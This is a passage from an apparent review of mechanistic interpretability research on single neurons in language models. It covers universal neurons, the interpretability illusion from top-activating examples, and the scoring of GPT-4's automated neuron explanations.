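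3. Train a simple classifier to recognise French passages, but allow it to use only k neurons.
4. Set k to 1, which leaves the single neuron that best separates French from the rest.
5. Record that neuron's activation at every token of a larger body of text.

The last step matters because a neuron that fired only on French nouns would also have a high average activation on French passages. The French neuron fires on French tokens in general.

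Gurnee and colleagues then fixed the neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other languages barely changed. This is a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288, and it shows that the neuron helps the model predict French text and doesn't merely correlate with it. In Pythia-6.9B, which has about 43 times as many neurons, removing a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model may spread the same information over more neurons, although this experiment alone can't show that.

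The same search turned up neurons for particular programming languages and for particular sources of text, such as documents from the US patent office. A neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in code written in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one role of these neurons is to distinguish different uses of the same token.

Probing can also mislabel a neuron, because it only considers the concepts that the researcher has labelled. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that recognise the names of particular kinds of athlete and found some that worked well. But the average activation for each token showed that most of these neurons respond to everything about a sport, including its players, and that the "hockey player" neuron seems to respond to Canada.

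Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found neurons of this type in GPT-2 small almost entirely from the model's weights. An attention head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. It divides each token's raw weight by the total for all these tokens so that the weights add up to one, which means every token affects the weight of every other. Normally, you therefore can't tell how much one word contributes without running the model.

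Gibson noticed that some first-layer heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens are there. For these heads the total is fairly stable. Gibson therefore measured it once, on a single "calibration text", and treated it as a constant for six of the 12 heads. Their combined contribution to neuron j's input then becomes a simple sum over the tokens in the text:

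contribution to neuron j ≈ Σ pos_i · c_j(x_i)

Here pos_i depends only on the position of token i, and c_j(x_i) is a fixed score for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by this score shows which surrounding tokens raise or lower the neuron's activation. For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "London", "favour", "whilst" and "NHS", and the lowest include "color", "Texas", "gotten" and "GOP". Gibson concludes that the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It did not fire on the calibration text, so a search through that text alone would have missed it.

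Gibson's method picked out more than 100 first-layer neurons, including ones for astronomy, religion and program code. Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads. This supports the arithmetic but doesn't test labels such as "astronomy", which rest on the lists of tokens and a few trial texts. The approximation also works less well on unusual text. For example, it consistently underestimates the religion neuron's input on the Bible, where very common words like "the" and "of" occur at an abnormal rate. The scores also assume that the current token is "the". A neuron's activation depends on the current token as well as the surrounding text, so the surrounding text alone may not be enough to make it fire.

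### The same neuron in five different models

If two models that start from different random weights both develop a neuron for the same thing, the neuron is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to look for clear neurons without deciding in advance what they should respond to. They expected neurons that recur across models to be monosemantic more often than other neurons.

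Researchers compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and calculated the correlation between the activations of each neuron in the first model and those of every neuron in the other four. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations always rise and fall together.

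With 98,304 candidates in each model, the best match might be fairly good by chance. To estimate how good, they mixed the neurons in each layer with a random matrix, which destroys the special status of the neuron axes, and searched for the best match again. They called the difference the excess correlation:

excess = average over the four models of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixed ones)

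A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all of them, and the match tended to be at a similar depth.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't fully explain the differences in share, since Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, but its share is less than a third as large. The two models differ in training data and in several details of architecture and training.

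Before the activation function, a universal neuron's values are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The values of most other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the label explains:

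score = 1 − [(1 − β) · variance on "no" tokens + β · variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

where β is the share of "yes" tokens. As an invented example, take a label that applies to 1% of tokens. The neuron's activation averages 5 on these tokens, with a variance of 1, and averages 0 on all others, with a variance of 0.01. The total variance is about 0.267, of which only 0.020 remains within the two groups, so the score is about 0.93. A useless label would score close to zero.

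The most common families were these, with layers counted from 0:

| Family | When the neuron fires | Where it mostly occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token is at a certain place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
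| Syntax | The token is, for example, a plural or a negation | Throughout |
| Semantic | The text has a certain topic, source or language | No single region reported |

Unigram neurons were the most common. Some respond differently to a word standing alone and to the same letters inside a longer word, such as "an" by itself and the "an" in "gigantism". In one group of unigram neurons, each fires most strongly on a single letter of the alphabet and more weakly on tokens that start with it. Of the 26 letters, 18 have at least one such universal neuron. The semantic neurons include one for medical text, several for text that isn't in English, and separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

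Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within the same model, which seems wasteful. Judging by their weights, very few of these are exact copies. The model may be averaging several slightly different estimates of the same thing. Or the neurons may share a common feature while each also responds to different rare ones. If so, some universal neurons are polysemantic. A correlation over 100 million tokens could miss this, because a feature that occurs a few hundred times would barely affect it.

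The 1–5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons are clear. Some universal neurons may have hidden extra meanings, and a neuron can be clear in one model without having a counterpart in the others. The models in the study also differed only in their random starting weights. Models that differ in size or training data would probably have less in common.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that were universal was already 4.74% a quarter of the way through training and reached 5.71% at three-quarters. At that later point, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.33% and a threshold of 0.6 would have given 2.41%, so the percentage depends heavily on the threshold. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The figure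 was above 90% in layers 10 and 11, while the layers just before the middle were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had very little effect, which is hard to believe if it means removing about 94% of the neurons in the model. Elsewhere the paper refers to "control" neurons, so the comparison group may have been smaller. Until someone repeats the experiment with groups of equal size, the result is weak evidence that the models' predictions depend mostly on universal neurons.

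### Neurons for position, and neurons that never fire

Some neurons have a clear meaning that has nothing to do with words. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much a token's position in the text reveals about whether a neuron is active. If f is the share of all tokens on which the neuron fires and f_p is the share at position p, the mutual information is the average over all positions of

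f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))

A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0. One that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues counted every neuron that scored above 0.05 as positional. They tested the neurons on Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and program code, so a neuron with the same pattern in all three is very unlikely to be responding to content.

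The strongest positional neurons in OPT-125M switch on and off at regular intervals through the text. Ten of them in the second layer have similar patterns, each shifted a little from the last, and together they cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more don't have these neurons, and their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as firing only after a certain point. The regular patterns also take a long time to learn. When Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model, the patterns were absent after 150,000 training batches and present after 300,000.

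OPT and GPT-2 both add position information to the residual stream at the start, so it is odd that they also have neurons that respond to position. Voita and colleagues trained another model without that information, and it still developed positional neurons, though not ones that switch on and off at regular intervals. Gurnee and colleagues later used the same method to find positional neurons in GPT-2 small.

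Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the OPT models and found that in some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero throughout. Nearly all of these "dead" neurons are in the first half of the model, and larger models have more of them. Some may never fire on any input, while others may be very specific detectors for something too rare to appear in the sample.

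OPT-350M has no dead neurons, and it is also the only OPT model that applies normalisation after each block instead of before it. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, whose output is rarely exactly zero, so the OPT count of dead neurons doesn't apply directly to them.

### How neurons change from early to late layers

Elhage and colleagues proposed a rough pattern in 2022, based on their SoLU models. Neurons in the early layers often join tokens into meaningful units, and one fires on "ing" when it completes the word "Trending". Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract properties, and one fires on numbers only when they count people. Neurons in the late layers turn words back into tokens. One in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" one piece at a time.

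Later studies of ordinary models support the two ends of this pattern. Token detectors in OPT and unigram neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the early layers. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues examined which tokens each neuron's output weights promote or suppress. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the logits of one coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Close to the end, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower the logits of such a set. All five versions of GPT-2 medium show this, and five Pythia models largely do too. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers promote or suppress a set of tokens, although a few late neurons mainly adjust the confidence of the model's predictions.

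Neurons for languages and topics appear in different layers in different models. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that they are mostly in the middle layers of Pythia, whereas Gibson found over 100 of them in the first layer of GPT-2 small. This is partly because Pythia's first-layer neurons, unlike GPT-2's, receive only the current token.

Early layers also contain some of the least clear neurons. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found many early neurons that fire on a wide range of unrelated word sequences, and Elhage and colleagues made almost no progress in interpreting the early layers of their ordinary models. Voita and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both findings. Early layers deal largely with words and short phrases, and a very large model has enough neurons to give some of these their own neuron. Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons in a layer and a vocabulary of about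 50,000 tokens, so most words, and nearly all phrases, would have to share neurons.

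## How many neurons show a clear pattern, and when does the pattern mislead?

Researchers found most of the neurons in the previous section by searching for them or by picking out the clearest cases. To measure how common clear neurons are, researchers have to sample neurons without knowing whether they are clear, then count the ones that are. Only a few groups have done this, and their figures range from 28% to 100%, mostly because they counted different things.

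### Four counts

The most careful count of neurons with a clear pattern comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022), who tested whether the SoLU activation function makes neurons easier to interpret. It did in most of their models. They also sampled 60 neurons from each of the ordinary models they used for comparison, which had 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers.

Some of the researchers served as judges. For each neuron, a judge saw about 20 excerpts, each a few paragraphs long, with the strongest firings shaded in red. After one or two minutes, the judge marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of those firings. The word "apple" or any phrase related to music would count. The judges saw neurons from ordinary and SoLU models in random order, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from.

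About 35% of the neurons from ordinary models passed. The share was similar at every size, including 33% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons per model, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so small differences between sizes would not show up. Differences between judges were larger. Two of the three passed about 40% of these neurons and the third passed about 20%, apparently because the third ignored small activations less often.

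Elhage and colleagues say that this measures only whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation at first glance. The first guess may be wrong, and a simple, correct description may take more than two minutes to find. They contrast this with work on an image model, where establishing that a handful of neurons detect curves took two papers and seven lines of evidence.

Geva and colleagues had annotators read the top 25 excerpts for each of 160 random neurons. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the excerpts fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word, while in layers 10 to 16 they were mostly semantic.

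In *Interpreting Transformers through Activation Sparsity*, a Stanford student project, Smalling and Saberi studied neurons in T5, a model whose encoder reads a text and whose decoder writes a response. They ran a 220-million-parameter version on about 10,000 reading-comprehension questions and counted a neuron as firing when it was among the ten most active in its layer. They kept only neurons that fired between 1% and 2% of the time, which left 298 of about 3,000 in the last decoder layer. They then gave GPT-3.5 the list of tokens on which each neuron fired and asked whether the list had a theme. GPT-3.5 found one for 117 of the 298 neurons, or 39%.

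The most recent of the four counts covers a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 random neurons from one middle layer and showed a single judge the ten texts that activated each neuron most strongly. The judge found a clear pattern for 14 of them, or 28%. Six of those responded to something superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and eight to a broader concept. Gemma's neurons are gated, so their activations can also be negative, but the judge saw only texts with positive activations. A neuron whose clear pattern was in its negative activations would therefore not have been counted.

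| Model | Neurons judged | Judge | What counted as a pass | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary models, 1 to 64 layers | 300, random | Researchers, 1–2 minutes per neuron | One rule explains 80% of the strongest firings | About 35% |
| 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia | 160, random | One graduate student per neuron | A pattern in at least 3 of 25 excerpts | 100% |
| T5, last decoder layer | 298, selected by how often they fire | GPT-3.5 | Up to three themes in a list of tokens | 39% |
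| Gemma-2-2B, one middle layer | 50, random | One researcher | A clear pattern in ten texts | 28% |

### Why the percentages don't compare

One fully annotated neuron shows how much depends on the definition of a pattern. Geva and colleagues print all 25 excerpts for a neuron in the fifth layer of their model. Of these, 21 end in "press", which the annotator recorded as a shallow pattern. The annotator also recorded a semantic pattern in four excerpts about the news media, three of which also end in "press". Three excerpts fit neither pattern. Two of these end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three excerpts.

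This neuron has two patterns under that study's rules. It would count as interpretable under the 80% rule, since "ends in press" covers 84% of the excerpts. A reader who cares more about meaning than spelling might call it polysemantic, because the excerpts involve game buttons, journalists and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. The annotator's labels are also debatable. For example, "At the post-match press" is presumably about journalists, but it has only the shallow label.

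Some patterns overlap, and a pattern that covers three of 25 excerpts may be a minor part of what the neuron responds to, so an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't mean 3.6 unrelated features.

The T5 figure has the opposite problem, because a neuron could pass with several unrelated themes. The instructions to GPT-3.5 included a sample list of pasta dishes and roads, with the correct answer "Yes: mostly Italian food and infrastructure". Smalling and Saberi report that the neurons that passed were almost always polysemantic. One responded to immunology and photosynthesis, and another to German geography and historical figures. Most of these neurons would probably have failed the 80% rule. Smalling and Saberi also chose the layer that seemed to have the most interpretable neurons and excluded neurons that fire very often or very rarely, so 39% isn't an estimate for the whole model.

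The counts for ordinary models and for Gemma are the most similar in design. The difference between their results, 35% and 28%, is well within the margin of error for a sample of 50. But the models differ in size, training data and type of neuron, so the agreement may be partly luck.

A neuron can pass even the strictest of these rules and still respond to a second feature. For example, it passes if 16 of its 20 excerpts are about music and the other four are in Korean.

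### The interpretability illusion

Geva's annotators saw only text from Wikipedia, and the T5 project used only one set of questions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) found that the choice of text can completely change the pattern a neuron appears to show. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and isn't built to predict the next token. They took the model's final-layer vector at a special token that marks the start of the input, which gave them 768 numbers for each sentence, and called each of the 768 positions a neuron. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences in a dataset by that neuron's value and read the top ones.

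The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested a clear description in each of three datasets, but the three descriptions had nothing in common. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, including Eric Clapton's "Angel" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia all began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and described an event. In the top sentences from novels, someone was taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

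To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They then made sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or random sentences from a dataset. Two judges looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

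| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both judges saw a pattern | Judges disagreed | Neither saw a pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Ten at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Across the four datasets, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns each on average. Neuron 221 was therefore fairly typical.

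In theory, BERT's final vector, like the residual stream, has no special axes, so it isn't very surprising that random directions did as well as neurons. It is more surprising that a random direction produces a convincing pattern four times out of five. Shi and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, a convincing description doesn't distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction.

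### Where the false patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only BERT's vector for it, so the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of the space. The sentences that score highest along any one direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

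The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along a given direction in a dataset are often close to one another and therefore alike. They can share a clear pattern that doesn't show what the direction represents in general, and the sentences furthest along the same direction in another dataset may share a different pattern.

They tested this by comparing how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. If the pattern comes from a local cluster, the two sets of similarities should match. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions in which the judges saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But both overlaps are tiny, so the test supports the explanation without showing how much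 of the illusion local clusters account for.

A few strange sentences don't seem to explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions, and even the most unusual 10%. The most unusual 1% had filled 48% of all the top places in the lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons.

The third cause is the judges. One found 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another found 23 in 40. In the random sets, at least one of the two judges saw a pattern 15 times out of 29, so a single judge would be a poor safeguard. Geva and colleagues relied on one judge for each neuron, and their minimum of three excerpts out of 25 may not have excluded coincidences. Even with the stricter minimum of three sentences out of ten, two judges agreed on a pattern in 14% of random sets.

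The 80% rule gives better protection against false patterns. In the random sets with a pattern, the pattern covered about five of the ten sentences on average, well short of the eight the rule requires. But none of the four counts included random excerpts or random directions for people to judge, so their rate of false patterns is unknown.

Some of the BERT directions have a meaning that holds across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, 1.7% of neuron–token pairs should show such a trend. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% did, and 1.9% did in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce in all four at once. Most of the trends were specific to certain kinds of text, but a small share were general. Reading a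 neuron's top ten sentences is a bad way to find the general trends, because those sentences usually share something more conspicuous.

### Can the same thing happen to an MLP neuron?

The BERT study doesn't answer this question directly. It used one number per sentence, whereas studies of MLP neurons use one per token. It focused on the final layer and examined two other layers only informally. MLP neurons also have a privileged basis, which BERT's final vector in theory lacks.

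A neuron that responds to two features, one more strongly than the other, can produce the same illusion without BERT's geometry. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation averages 8 on citations and 5 on Korean text, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and that a corpus contains 1,000 tokens of each. The 20 strongest activations will all be above about 10. A Korean token would have to be five standard deviations above average to reach that level, and the chance that even one of the 1,000 does is well under one in a thousand. The neuron therefore looks like a pure citation neuron, although Korean text accounts for 38% of its total activation. In a corpus without citations, the top 20 would all be Korean.

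Mixing several corpora before ranking doesn't necessarily help. In the BERT study, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, all ten of one dataset's top sentences scored higher than any in the other, so a combined top ten would have shown only one dataset's pattern. Ranking each corpus separately avoids this problem. Based on the BERT result, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends either choosing the dataset carefully or confirming a description on several datasets.

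*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a statistical version of this check. It repeatedly resamples the dataset, measures how often the description changes, and reports a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the true one. This is a good test of whether a description depends on a few excerpts that happened to be sampled. But resampling can't add kinds of text that the dataset lacks, so a corpus without Korean would still give a stable but incomplete answer.

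The problem should be smaller for the very small models trained on TinyStories. Their training data is nearly all children's stories, so a corpus of such stories covers almost everything their neurons learned to respond to. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on many kinds of text, so testing them on any single kind covers much less of what their neurons respond to.

### What the strongest firings leave out

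A neuron's weaker activations often fit its description less well. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a unit from their sparse autoencoder that responds to Arabic script. They chose it because it was unusually clean and because a program can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens when the unit's activation was above 5, but only 25% when it was barely active. The weak activations aren't random, since 25% is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training data (0.13%). An ordinary neuron, not selected for being clean, may well do worse.

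Typical activations can suggest a different label from the strongest ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how units in several models respond to labelled news stories. One unit in a Llama model is mostly associated with business news. Near its average activation, the stories were about banks and company earnings. At the upper end they shifted towards technology companies and software, and at the lower end towards world affairs. A list of top examples would have made it look like a technology unit. The evidence is thin, with only a few printed excerpts, and the units studied are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons.

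A feature can also be almost entirely missing from the neurons' top examples. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of all 512 neurons in the one-layer model for Arabic script and found a single excerpt, in the list of a neuron whose other examples were almost all English. Yet the model does represent Arabic script, because the autoencoder could recover it from the activations of those same neurons. The neuron whose activations best matched the autoencoder's Arabic unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its firings. A catalogue of this model's neurons based on top examples would therefore miss the Arabic feature.

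Elhage and colleagues also acknowledge that when a neuron failed to fire where it should have, their judges saw the failure only if the same excerpt also contained a strong firing. A neuron that fires on only some musical phrases would therefore have been judged a music neuron.

### What top examples are still good for

Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. Top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that this would be a reasonable guide to whether it is monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it. They were most doubtful about models designed to make strong activations clean, because such a model can improve its score while its weaker activations stay as mixed as before. The ordinary models were not designed this way, so their 35%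 baseline is less suspect, but it still describes only strong activations. The share of neurons that are monosemantic at every activation level could be lower, if weaker activations hide second features, or higher, if many neurons have a single meaning that takes more than two minutes to find.

For similar reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers can't rely on top examples alone. It adds that these examples show only a correlation between a kind of text and a high activation, not what in the text causes the activation.

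Top examples can still establish that a neuron responds to something. The word "press" makes up a tiny fraction of Wikipedia, so finding it in 21 of 25 top excerpts can't be a coincidence, and that neuron does fire strongly on "press". Top examples can also refute the claim that a neuron has one meaning. If ten of the strongest firings are on citations and ten are on Korean, more data can't show that the neuron responds only to citations. But top examples can't show that a neuron responds to "press" and nothing else.

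## Can a language model write and check the descriptions?

Reading top excerpts by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to read the excerpts for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, describe each neuron, and check the descriptions.

### Explain, predict, score

The method has three steps, which they repeated for every neuron:

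1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives some of the neuron's top excerpts as a list of tokens, with the activation next to each token. It writes a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
2. *Predict.* In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the description and some new excerpts. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. *Score.* A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

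Accounts of the first step differ slightly. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI took the five excerpts on which each neuron fired most strongly, from a pool of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. The course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give a pool of 50,000 and the top 20 excerpts. In both accounts, each description is based only on a small number of excerpts where the neuron fired most strongly.

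If a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens, then

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the predictions are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both average 2. The differences from the average are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2), so the score is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97, which is nearly perfect even though the description missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired.

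Predictions of (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), which mark only the weaker firing, would have scored exactly 0. Strong firings therefore dominate the score. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would also have scored 0.97.

OpenAI also tried a more demanding measure. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

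ablation score = 1 − (change when using the predictions) / (change when using the neuron's average)

A score of 1 means that replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions doesn't change the output, and a score of 0 means that the predictions do no better than a constant. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute. People also tended to prefer the descriptions with higher correlations.

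### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a description that scored at least 0.8, but called most of them "not very interesting". It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not describe well. A later count found about 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in early layers, where neurons for single words are common.

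The scores depend on which excerpts the predictions cover. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, so a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will probably not fire in any of them, leaving no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts, usually five of each. These scores were higher, but still low for most neurons.

Descriptions written by people scored better than GPT-4's. Larger models wrote slightly better descriptions than smaller ones and predicted activations more accurately, though still less accurately than people. Scores were much lower when the neurons being described came from larger models. OpenAI suggested that this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

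A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 failed to find one, or that GPT-4 found one but failed to use it when predicting. Three further experiments help separate these possibilities.

- Lee and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and activations with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. For random neurons, this raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.096 to 0.125, but GPT-4's only from 0.121 to 0.124. GPT-4 had apparently not been struggling with the format.
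- Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gave GPT-4's descriptions of 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model released in 2026 that chooses between stated answers. Jev's predictions scored 0.197 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's. A newer predictor helped, but not much.
- OpenAI started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted them to make their descriptions score better. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer.

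The last result shows that GPT-4 could describe some directions in this layer and predict their activations well, so the neurons are probably much of the problem. It doesn't show that the model being studied uses those directions, because OpenAI chose them for their scores.

Individual scores are also noisy. Lee and colleagues took neurons with an original score above 0.35 and had GPT-4 describe them again in the original format, and the new descriptions averaged 0.23. Lee and colleagues used a weaker model for the predictions, which explains some of the drop, but neurons selected for high scores will also include some whose first score was high by chance.

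### What a mixture of top and random excerpts misses

Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses this example to show how easily a description that is too broad can get a perfect score. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can only show up if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

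1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the wrong description scores as well as the right one.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests for this weakness on units in image and language models. It takes the correct labels for a concept, adds an equal number of false labels at random, and checks whether the score falls. When the score was the correlation over a whole dataset, it fell for 99.9% of units. When the score was computed on half top-activating and half random examples, it fell for only about 60%. This mixture was better at catching descriptions that were too narrow, as its score fell for 88% of units when half of the correct labels were removed.

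Chen also found that, on this mixture, a simple rule that ignores the description beat GPT-4's predictions for 287 of the 400 neurons. The rule, which scored 0.227 on average, predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. GPT-4 can't have used this rule, because it didn't know which excerpts were the top ones. But a description that conveys only the general topic of the top excerpts, without indicating which words matter, could earn a similar score.

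The scores do contain some information about the descriptions. When Chen shuffled the descriptions between neurons, Jev's average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. Chen found no evidence that published rankings based on such scores are wrong. But a score of 0.2 is only weak evidence that anyone has worked out what a neuron responds to.

### How good are the best descriptions?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, an excellent score by OpenAI's measure.

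Their first test checks whether a neuron fires on every string its description covers and on no others, counting any activation above zero as firing. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers then searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

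The descriptions were very often wrong. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues report these figures as a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The average F1 was 0.56, far better than the zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

Within this group, descriptions with higher explanation scores weren't more accurate. The correlation between explanation score and F1 was −0.1. The explanation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, it would clearly be a mistake to trust a description more because it scored 0.95 instead of 0.85.

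Some errors suggest that a neuron has a clear meaning that GPT-4 got slightly wrong. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron also fires on names like "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tends not to fire on days that don't follow "on". GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers changed "a negligible impact" to "a drastic impact", and made similar changes to other sentences, the neuron fired about as strongly as before. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small.

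Cases involving opposites seem to be a minority. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions whose neurons also fired on other things, and found at least six that involved opposites. Most of the unexpected firings had no clear connection to the description but formed coherent concepts of their own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

Vague wording makes the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers cheese, or all Italian food, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous test sentences, but someone still has to decide what each description means.

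The threshold of zero also makes the test harsh, because it counts even the weakest activations, which often fit a description less well.

The second test checks whether the neurons carry the concept in a way the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. The researchers run the model on this prompt, but replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

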